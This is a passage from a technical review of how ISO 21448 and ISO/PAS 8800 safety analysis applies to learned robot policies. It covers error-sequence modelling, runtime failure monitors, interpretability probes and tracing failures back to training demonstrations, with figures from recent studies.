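Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) for describing errors over time. It adds two terms to ISO's basic model. A hazardous error sequence is a particular series of errors that leads to hazardous behaviour, and a hazardous error pattern describes a class of such sequences.

Their method for finding these patterns is called MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors). It works backwards from the harm:

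1. Model the scene and the intended behaviour, and check that the intended behaviour is safe.
2. Add deviations to the model, and find how long they must last to cause a collision of each severity.
3. Take the components in reverse order, and find all the input errors that would make each one produce those deviations.
4. Test how often these errors occur under different conditions.

In one example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s. It plans to brake gently for 15 seconds and checks for the vehicle ten times a second. The analysis shows that fewer than 19 missed detections in those 150 checks cannot cause a crash, but 19 or more might, depending on when they occur.

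In one simulated run, a car's first error puts it in a state that makes its second error dangerous. The car stops braking for 1.9 seconds, which is harmless by itself but means it then needs to brake twice as hard as planned. It stops braking again, for 2.1 seconds, and hits another vehicle at 6 m/s despite braking fully at the end.

The same analysis works for the mug. Suppose its centre is 10 cm from the edge and each missed grasp pushes it 3 cm outwards. The mug falls on the fourth miss, when the pushes total more than 10 cm. The hazardous error pattern is therefore a series of pushes totalling more than 10 cm towards the edge, with nothing moving the mug back. The chances in this table are made up for illustration.

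| Attempt | Distance to the edge beforehand | Chance of a miss, if always the same | Chance of a miss, if the edge makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 7 cm | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 4 cm | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 cm | 10% | 70% |
| All four miss | | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 95 |

If each miss makes the next one more likely, the mug falls about 100 times as often. A test that ended after the first attempt would give a miss rate of 10% in both cases and would not reveal the hazard. The pushing robot whose small corrections sent slippery objects away from the goal had a similar problem. Engineers who know the pattern can interrupt it without retraining the policy, for example by making the robot stop after two misses.

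MoSAFE is harder to apply inside a learned policy. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider it usually infeasible to specify a deep neural network's behaviour precisely enough to reason backwards through it, so they estimate its error rates by testing. In the mug example, an engineer can use physics to work out which series of motions would push the mug off the table, but can only find out how often the policy produces one by testing it.

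### Separating the scene from the robot's own errors

After a failure, engineers need to know whether the robot was likely to fail from the start or became likely to fail along the way. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment to evaluate failure alarms, but it also provides evidence on this question. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot and its policy every eight or ten steps. They then restored each saved state at least four times and let the robot continue with small random disturbances. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of its success rate was at least 50%.

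If a failed attempt contains no recoverable state, the scene was probably too hard for the policy from the start. Otherwise, the robot had a good chance of succeeding at some point during the attempt and lost it.

| Policy and test | Failed attempts | Failed attempts with a recoverable state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary scenes with moderate execution noise | 51 | 50 |
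| OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary scenes with strong execution noise | 87 | 51 |

In ordinary scenes with moderate noise, the robot could have succeeded at the start of nearly every attempt that failed. A list of triggering conditions that covered only the scene would miss almost all of these failures. The share was lower with strong noise, which may be because even a fresh start was more likely to fail than to succeed (the robot failed in 87 of 150 attempts).

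The last recoverable state can come well before any visible accident. In the 14 recoverable failures in the first row, it came at a median of step 44 out of 220. Where the robot later dropped the object, it came a median of 34 steps before the drop.

Whether a state is recoverable also depends on what the robot can do next. The researchers tried a scripted recovery in which the robot pauses, puts down anything it is holding, backs away and then lets the policy continue. In the altered scenes, this raised the number of OpenVLA-OFT's failures with a recoverable state from 14 to 33, but with moderate noise in ordinary scenes, it lowered the number from 50 to 43.

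### Warning before a failure

Because a robot can reach dangerous states that nobody listed, many researchers are building monitors that detect an impending failure while the robot works. The two most important measures of such a monitor are its false-alarm rate (the share of successful attempts in which it raises an alarm) and its warning time (the gap between the alarm and the failure). Researchers usually date the failure to the first obvious mistake or the moment when progress stalls.

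Some monitors check directly for unfamiliar states. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this without examples of failure, by measuring how far the model's internal signals are from those in familiar situations and how much successive chunks of actions differ where they overlap. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) finds that monitors using a model's internal signals perform best.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict failures from these signals in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They trained it only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure, because later signals would teach it to recognize failures that had already happened. The network takes less than a millisecond per step and also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp.

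They then set the alarm threshold to meet two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures detected in time. Both targets held in every run where the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for earlier monitors. On tasks that the monitor had not seen, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for earlier monitors. This weaker result matters because engineers would most want the guarantee to hold when a robot is in an unfamiliar state.

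Monitors often raise an alarm only shortly before the failure, or after it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports alarms slightly before the failure on average. An earlier monitor, SAFE-MLP, raised them after the failure in three of four settings. In the worst of these, the delay averaged 27% of the attempt's length, or more than five seconds in a 20-second task. *ReAP* (2026) reports that, for π0, monitors that warned earlier than its own also raised many more false alarms.

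These averages leave out failures that the monitor missed, and language models estimated when each failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports alarms before the average start of failure, but some alarms may still have come after the failure they flagged had begun.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set several monitors to a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured the actual rate on new attempts. The rate was about 7% for a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper stops making progress, and averaged 26.5% for one based on SAFE. The progress monitor's alarms for OpenVLA-OFT came at step 133 on average, long after the typical last recoverable state.

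They also calculated when it is worth stopping and restarting the robot after an alarm. Even a detector that identified every failure immediately would not be worth using if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%. This calculation counts only time and resets, and every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. If a failure could scald someone, developers could reasonably accept far more false alarms, provided that stopping is safe.

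### Recording the trigger as a trajectory

When a failure builds up gradually, engineers can record a trajectory instead of a single condition. A hypothetical entry for the mug might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting scene | Mug of hot tea, 10 cm from the edge |
| Sequence | Two missed grasps, each pushing the mug 3 cm outwards |
| State reached | Mug 4 cm from the edge, gripper beside it |
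| Hazardous behaviour | Pushing the mug off the table in the next two attempts |
| Last chance to recover | Before the fourth attempt, by pulling the mug back |
| Condition for harm | Someone sitting at that side of the table |

This avoids choosing between the state and its cause, and it divides the risk into two parts that a team can test separately. With the higher chances of a miss from the earlier table, the robot reaches the recorded state in 3% of attempts (0.1 × 0.3). From there, the mug falls in 35% of cases (0.5 × 0.7). Multiplying the two gives about 1%, as before.

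A team has to measure the 3% by starting from the ordinary scene many times and letting the policy make its own errors. It can measure the 35% by starting from the recorded state, which avoids many uneventful runs. Besides placing the mug near the edge, the team then has to reproduce the arm's position and speed, its contact with the mug, and any recent images or unfinished chunk of actions that the policy is still using, because starting with the arm in its resting position would be a different test.

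A simulator can restore such a state exactly, but the restored runs need checking. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues repeated 3,000 runs from restored states, and the arm followed its original path every time. A separate check found that some restored runs did not reproduce the original camera noise, and the researchers had to repeat them. On a real arm, a team could replay the recorded commands up to the second miss and then hand control to the policy. The mug will end up in a slightly different place each time, so the team should measure its position and test a range of distances from the edge.

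Both measurements need repeating after retraining. A new policy might miss less often and reach the recorded state in only 0.1% of attempts, yet still push the mug off in 35% of the attempts that reach it. The state should then stay on the list, because a person can also leave a mug 4 cm from the edge.

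## Must the insufficiency be located inside the policy?

The entry for the mug lists a scene, a sequence of errors and a last chance to recover, but not the functional insufficiency behind the missed grasps. In a conventional car, engineers can often identify the insufficiency by pointing to a component, but a policy that turns camera images directly into motions has no such component.

### Components in a car and in a policy

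ISO 21448 models a system as elements that sense, plan and act. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, that element produces a bad output, which the standard calls an output insufficiency. A single-point insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour directly, while a multiple-point one does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements.

Identifying the element that contains an insufficiency can show how widely the problem applies. Conrad and Schildbach found that their planner's six-second horizon is too short at high speed if a stationary obstacle lies just beyond it. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within six seconds only from 30 m/s (108 km/h) or less. Engineers can therefore lengthen the horizon or limit the speed, and the same calculation applies to a broken-down lorry, a traffic jam and a fallen tree.

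A vision-language-action model has no planning horizon to inspect in this way. If it drops a full paint tin, it may have estimated the weight incorrectly, or it may have estimated the weight correctly but not learned to grip heavy objects harder. An engineer cannot tell which from the drop itself, and the model has no interface for reading the estimated weight.

ISO 21448's definitions do not strictly require developers to locate an insufficiency in a particular part of the policy. They allow an insufficiency at the level of the whole vehicle, and engineers could treat the entire policy as one element whose output is motion commands. But finding only that "the policy is insufficient" gives developers little guidance on how to change the design under clause 8.

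One position is that developers must locate the insufficiency to show that a fix is general. Suppose the robot drops a full paint tin in a test, then passes the same test after they retrain it. It may have learned to adjust its grip to the weight, or only to squeeze anything that looks like a paint tin. In the second case, it could still drop a full jar of honey.

On the opposing view, a tested link between a condition and the robot's behaviour is enough. If the robot drops full tins much more often than empty ones, engineers can list the condition, estimate its risk and forbid full tins without knowing what happens inside the network. A wrong explanation could also persuade the team to stop testing too early. The two sides disagree about whether evidence about the inside of a policy predicts its behaviour in untested conditions.

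### A throwing task with hidden physics

In *PhyDEX*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm pick up an object and throw it into a container beyond the arm's reach. They varied each object's mass from half to twice its normal value, its friction by up to 20%, and its centre of mass by up to 15 mm along each axis. None of these changes affected the object's appearance.

An object's mass hardly affects its path through the air, but it does affect the swing. A heavy object makes the arm lag behind its planned motion, and a slippery one can shift in the gripper. Small errors at release greatly change where the object lands. An object thrown at 45° and 3 m/s travels about 92 cm before falling back to its release height, but only 74 cm if it leaves the gripper 10% more slowly.

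The benchmark's nine tasks combine three types of object (uniform, off-centre and with a mass that changes during handling) with three types of target (one fixed, several fixed and one moving). Vo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each of three models for each task and gave every copy 50 attempts. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts, DynamicVLA in 0.2%, and ForceVLA, which also receives force readings from the wrist, in 2.4%. In total, the models succeeded in 16 of 1,350 attempts.

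| Where the attempt failed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Arm made no real progress towards the object | 28.8% |
| Arm arrived in a pose that did not allow a grasp | 22.0% |
| Gripper failed to secure the object or dropped it before release | 38.5% |
| Throw missed the target | 10.6% |

About 89% of failures came before the throw. Vo and colleagues attribute these mainly to the policies' limited ability to cope with varied camera views, object positions and kitchen layouts. The policies reached the throw in about a fifth of attempts, but then hit the target only 5.6% of the time, which the researchers attribute to "physical blindness".

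The stage at which a failure occurs does not establish its cause. An object that slips out during the swing counts as a grasping error, although its weight or friction may have caused the slip. The stage does matter for safety, because a badly thrown object is more likely to hurt someone than one still on the table. If developers fixed only the grasping, and throws still succeeded 5.6% of the time, about 94% of attempts would send an object somewhere unintended.

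### Supplying the missing facts

Vo and colleagues tested whether the policies lacked physical knowledge by giving them each object's true mass, centre of mass and friction as extra inputs. Success rose by 12.5 percentage points for GR00T N1.7 and 24 for ForceVLA. This is causal evidence because the researchers directly changed what information the policies received. The policies could use these facts and evidently had not obtained them fully from their cameras and sensors.

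DynamicVLA did not improve, but it grasped the object in only 3.57% of attempts in the main tests, so better information about the throw had little chance to help. The lack of improvement therefore does not show that the policy already had information about the properties.

The test covered only uniform objects and one fixed target, the easiest of the nine tasks. It supplied all three properties together, so the result does not show which one the policies lacked most. Vo and colleagues also do not state how strongly they randomised the scenes, although this has a large effect. Without any extra inputs, ForceVLA's success rate on the same task rose from 10% to 44% when they removed all randomisation.

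They then printed three cubes that look alike and had a real arm throw them into a basket. They trained each model on 300 demonstrations per cube and gave it 50 attempts with each cube.

| Cube | GR00T N1.7 | ForceVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16% | 58% |
| Metal insert near one corner | 12% | 56% |
| Hollow, with low-friction tape on the gripper | 4% | 40% |

DynamicVLA failed every time. Vo and colleagues credit ForceVLA's lead to its force sensor, which registers an object's weight once the arm lifts it. This is plausible, but the models differ in other ways. The hollow cube also changes both weight and friction, and the wrist camera may have seen the tape. In Hwang and colleagues' simulations, changing only the gripper's appearance made some policies fail.

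A cleaner test would use ForceVLA alone and feed it the force readings from the hollow cube while it throws the uniform one. If it then threw the uniform cube as though it were hollow, the throw would have to depend on the readings.

### Probing and steering internal signals

Some researchers use probes to look for the insufficiency in the network's internal signals. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as an object's weight, from those signals. If the probe succeeds, the signals contain the fact, but the policy may not use it.

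In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used probes to classify the type of prompt a model had received, such as correct, empty or negated. The probes were over 99% accurate in all five vision-language-action models they tested. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. An engineer who had seen only the probe results might have ruled out language handling as the problem.

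*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) argues that interpretability is most powerful when it explains the causal mechanisms behind an output. Finding those mechanisms requires changing the policy's internal signals and watching what the robot does. Grant and colleagues recorded signals from two late layers of π0.5 while it did one task, then used them to replace the signals in the same layers while it was supposed to do another. On a real arm, the robot switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never switched in 49 attempts without the recording, and switched once in 48 attempts with random changes of the same size, which suggests that a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself.

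Grant and colleagues next moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm reached for the old position and closed on air or on the wrong block. They conclude that the signals specify coordinates in the workspace, and they consider this an explanation for why such policies fail when objects move.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The recorded signals came from a scene with the object in its old position, so it is not surprising that they led the arm there. Without them, the same policy reached for the object in its new position. The experiment is useful for showing where the network represents a target position, but it does not show that the representation is faulty.

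Overwriting one pathway at a time comes closer to finding components. In the small model SmolVLA, overwriting the pathway that generates actions made the simulated robot reach for the wrong place, while overwriting the vision-language pathway mostly made it stall. This suggests a rough division between choosing a goal and moving towards it.

However, OpenVLA-OFT has no separate pathways to compare. Even in models that do, switching off a single internal feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations tested, probably because the network represents the same concept in several places. Locating an insufficiency in one policy therefore only suggests where to look for it in another.

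### Tracing failures to demonstrations

The cause may be easier to find in the training data than in the network. For instance, Park and colleagues linked crushed eggs to labels that recorded the gripper only as open or closed.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, trace failures to individual demonstrations. They estimate how the policy's expected result *J*, which counts a success as 1 and a failure as −1, would change if a demonstration ξ had slightly more weight in training:

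Ψ(ξ) = −∇*J*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

Here ℓ(ξ) is the training error on that demonstration, *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, and the gradients ∇ are with respect to the policy's weights. Since nobody can calculate *J* directly, the researchers estimate its gradient from recorded attempts, 25 for each real task. A demonstration gets a low score if it encouraged actions that the policy took in failed attempts. The researchers then remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrain the policy.

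In one task, a real arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and repositioned first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was not visible to any camera. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After retraining on the selected demonstrations, it picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

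In another task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf. Most demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull, which is wrong if another book lies on top. With a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the upper book fell. Removing the misleading demonstrations raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

An earlier method, Demo-SCORE, appears to have attributed the failures to the upper book because it was present in them. An engineer reading an incident log could easily reach the same conclusion. The triggering condition is better described as the combination of an upper book and a white background.

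The causal evidence comes from retraining, since the score is only an estimate. *TUCO* (2026) explains that researchers use such estimates because retraining repeatedly takes a lot of compute. A good control is to remove the same number of demonstrations at random, as Agia and colleagues do in one of their comparisons.

Even successful retraining may cover only the tested case. The researchers tested the bookshelf repair against the same white background that exposed the problem. In the bin task, nothing suggests that the new policy can sense where the weight is. It avoids the problem by lifting the bin, which may be acceptable under clause 8. But a bin too heavy to lift could become a triggering condition, although the original policy might have slid it without trouble.

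### Removing one disturbance at a time

Engineers can also leave the policy alone and change its input. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, define the effect of a visual disturbance *k* as

Δₖ = *r*(all disturbances present) − *r*(all except *k*)

where *r* is the probability of failure in the same scene. They measured failure rates in simulation with six disturbances: altered lighting, table appearance and camera view, an added object, blur, and fog. For each policy, they ran 200 undisturbed attempts and 100 with each of 23 single or combined disturbances. Comparing these rates gives causal evidence about the input, because the researchers controlled which disturbances were present.

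Removing one disturbance at a time can hide a joint cause. Suppose a robot fails in 90% of attempts with fog and blur, 85% with either one, and 10% with neither. Removing the fog or the blur alone lowers the failure rate by only five points, so neither seems important, but removing both lowers it by 80 points. Sobolewski and colleagues' estimates for OpenVLA show this pattern for several pairs of disturbances. Their estimates for π0.5 were closer to a simple sum of the individual effects.

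From the result, engineers can identify which condition to correct, but not which part of the network is weak. If the policy has modules, replacing one can help locate the weakness. For w²VLA, which has a separate planner, a team could supply the correct skill and object by hand. If the robot then succeeds, the planner probably chose wrongly, and if it still fails, the policy itself needs to be examined.

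### Automated diagnosis

Repeating every failure with and without each disturbance is slow and, on a real robot, can be dangerous. Sobolewski and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate Δₖ from one camera image and the instruction. Under combined disturbances, its estimates differed from the measured effects by an average of 10 percentage points for OpenVLA and 6 for π0.5. Three general-purpose vision-language models, prompted to assign responsibility, were off by 24 to 31 points. A general model can usually detect fog in an image, but it has no information about how strongly fog affects a particular policy.

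The trained network also worked as a monitor on a real arm that put a cube in a bowl. In one run, it gave high scores to fog and poor lighting and a low score to a distracting object. After the lighting improved, the predicted risk fell and the robot succeeded. This is encouraging, but only a matching run without the correction could show whether the better lighting caused the success. The network also covers only the visual disturbances it trained on, so it could not identify a slippery cube. *ProTracer* (2026) instead guides its diagnosis with proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body, and this approach may work better for physical causes.

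Fixed rules can also diagnose failures automatically. *HumanCLAW* (2026) uses them for a simulated humanoid that has to find a seat, walk to it and sit down. If the seat first comes into view after step 70 of 100, for example, the rules label the failure "find too late". These labels are easy to reproduce, but the first rule that matches determines the label, so a second problem may be missed. The labels also describe what happened more than why it happened. To test whether lateness caused the failure, engineers could give the humanoid another 50 steps and see whether it sits down.

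### Checking a repair on held-out conditions

All these methods can produce a convincing explanation for the failures at hand. A stricter test is whether the explanation predicts behaviour in conditions that played no part in finding it. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Set some conditions aside before the diagnosis begins.
2. Use the others to find a suspected insufficiency and repair it.
3. Write down how the repaired policy should behave in the held-out conditions if the explanation is right, and if it is wrong.
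4. Test the old and new policies in the held-out conditions, and repeat the original tests to check that nothing has become worse.

In a held-out test, the difference between training and test conditions matters as much as keeping them separate. *LEAF* (2026) takes all its training demonstrations from some random versions of each task and reserves another version for evaluation. This prevents the policy from training on its own test, but a new version of the same task may still be quite similar. *RoboIRS* (2026) steers a policy's internal signals to try to restore its performance under task changes it has not seen, which is a harder test than new attempts at familiar tasks. Goel and colleagues' retrained USB-plug policies still need a held-out test.

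Suppose a robot throws heavy cubes badly, so developers add a force sensor and retrain it with red cubes of 0.5 and 1 kg. Constructed tests could then show whether the robot adjusts its throw to a cube's weight or has only learned to handle the red cubes.

| Held-out test | If the policy uses the measured weight | If it learned only the red cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube of 0.75 kg | Succeeds | May succeed |
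| Blue cube of 1 kg | Succeeds | Probably fails |
| Red cube of 1 kg with force readings from the 0.5 kg cube | Throws badly | Throws as before |

The last test is the most informative because the explanation predicts a failure there. It belongs in a simulator or an empty, fenced area. For the other tests, 59 independent attempts without a hazardous throw would put the rate of hazardous throws below 5% with 95% confidence.

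A tested link is therefore enough to justify listing a condition and keeping the robot away from it. Taking the condition off the list after a repair requires evidence about untested cases. Held-out tests provide some of this evidence without locating the insufficiency, but only for conditions like the ones the team set aside. Locating the insufficiency could justify a wider claim if it supported a calculation like the one for the six-second horizon. None of these robot studies supports such a calculation yet, so their findings about a policy's internals are most useful for choosing the next tests.

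### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 to AI systems. It proposes a causal model of where their functional insufficiencies come from, and uses the model to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Clause 6.7 covers the chain from cause to effect, classes of root causes, and the classification of errors by their effect on safety.

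Other parts of the document correspond closely to the methods tried on robots. Clause 11 includes a safety analysis of datasets, and clause 13 includes a safety analysis that starts from test results. Annex F is about identifying software units within systems that use neural networks, which is also difficult for an end-to-end policy. The final draft also lists attention or saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an output, and interpretable internal features. Both are in an informative annex, so they are guidance and not requirements.

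ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on principles for a safety argument that each project makes for itself. A team seems free to argue from a cause located inside the policy or from a tested link, as long as it can defend the evidence.

The document covers only series-production road vehicles and is being revised. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the vocabulary for a new series of standards, reached its first preparatory stage on 7 October 2026. Its scope refers to undesired behaviour "due to AI errors", whereas the 2024 scope begins its list of causes with output insufficiencies. The new wording might better fit a policy without separate elements, depending on how the standard defines an AI error.
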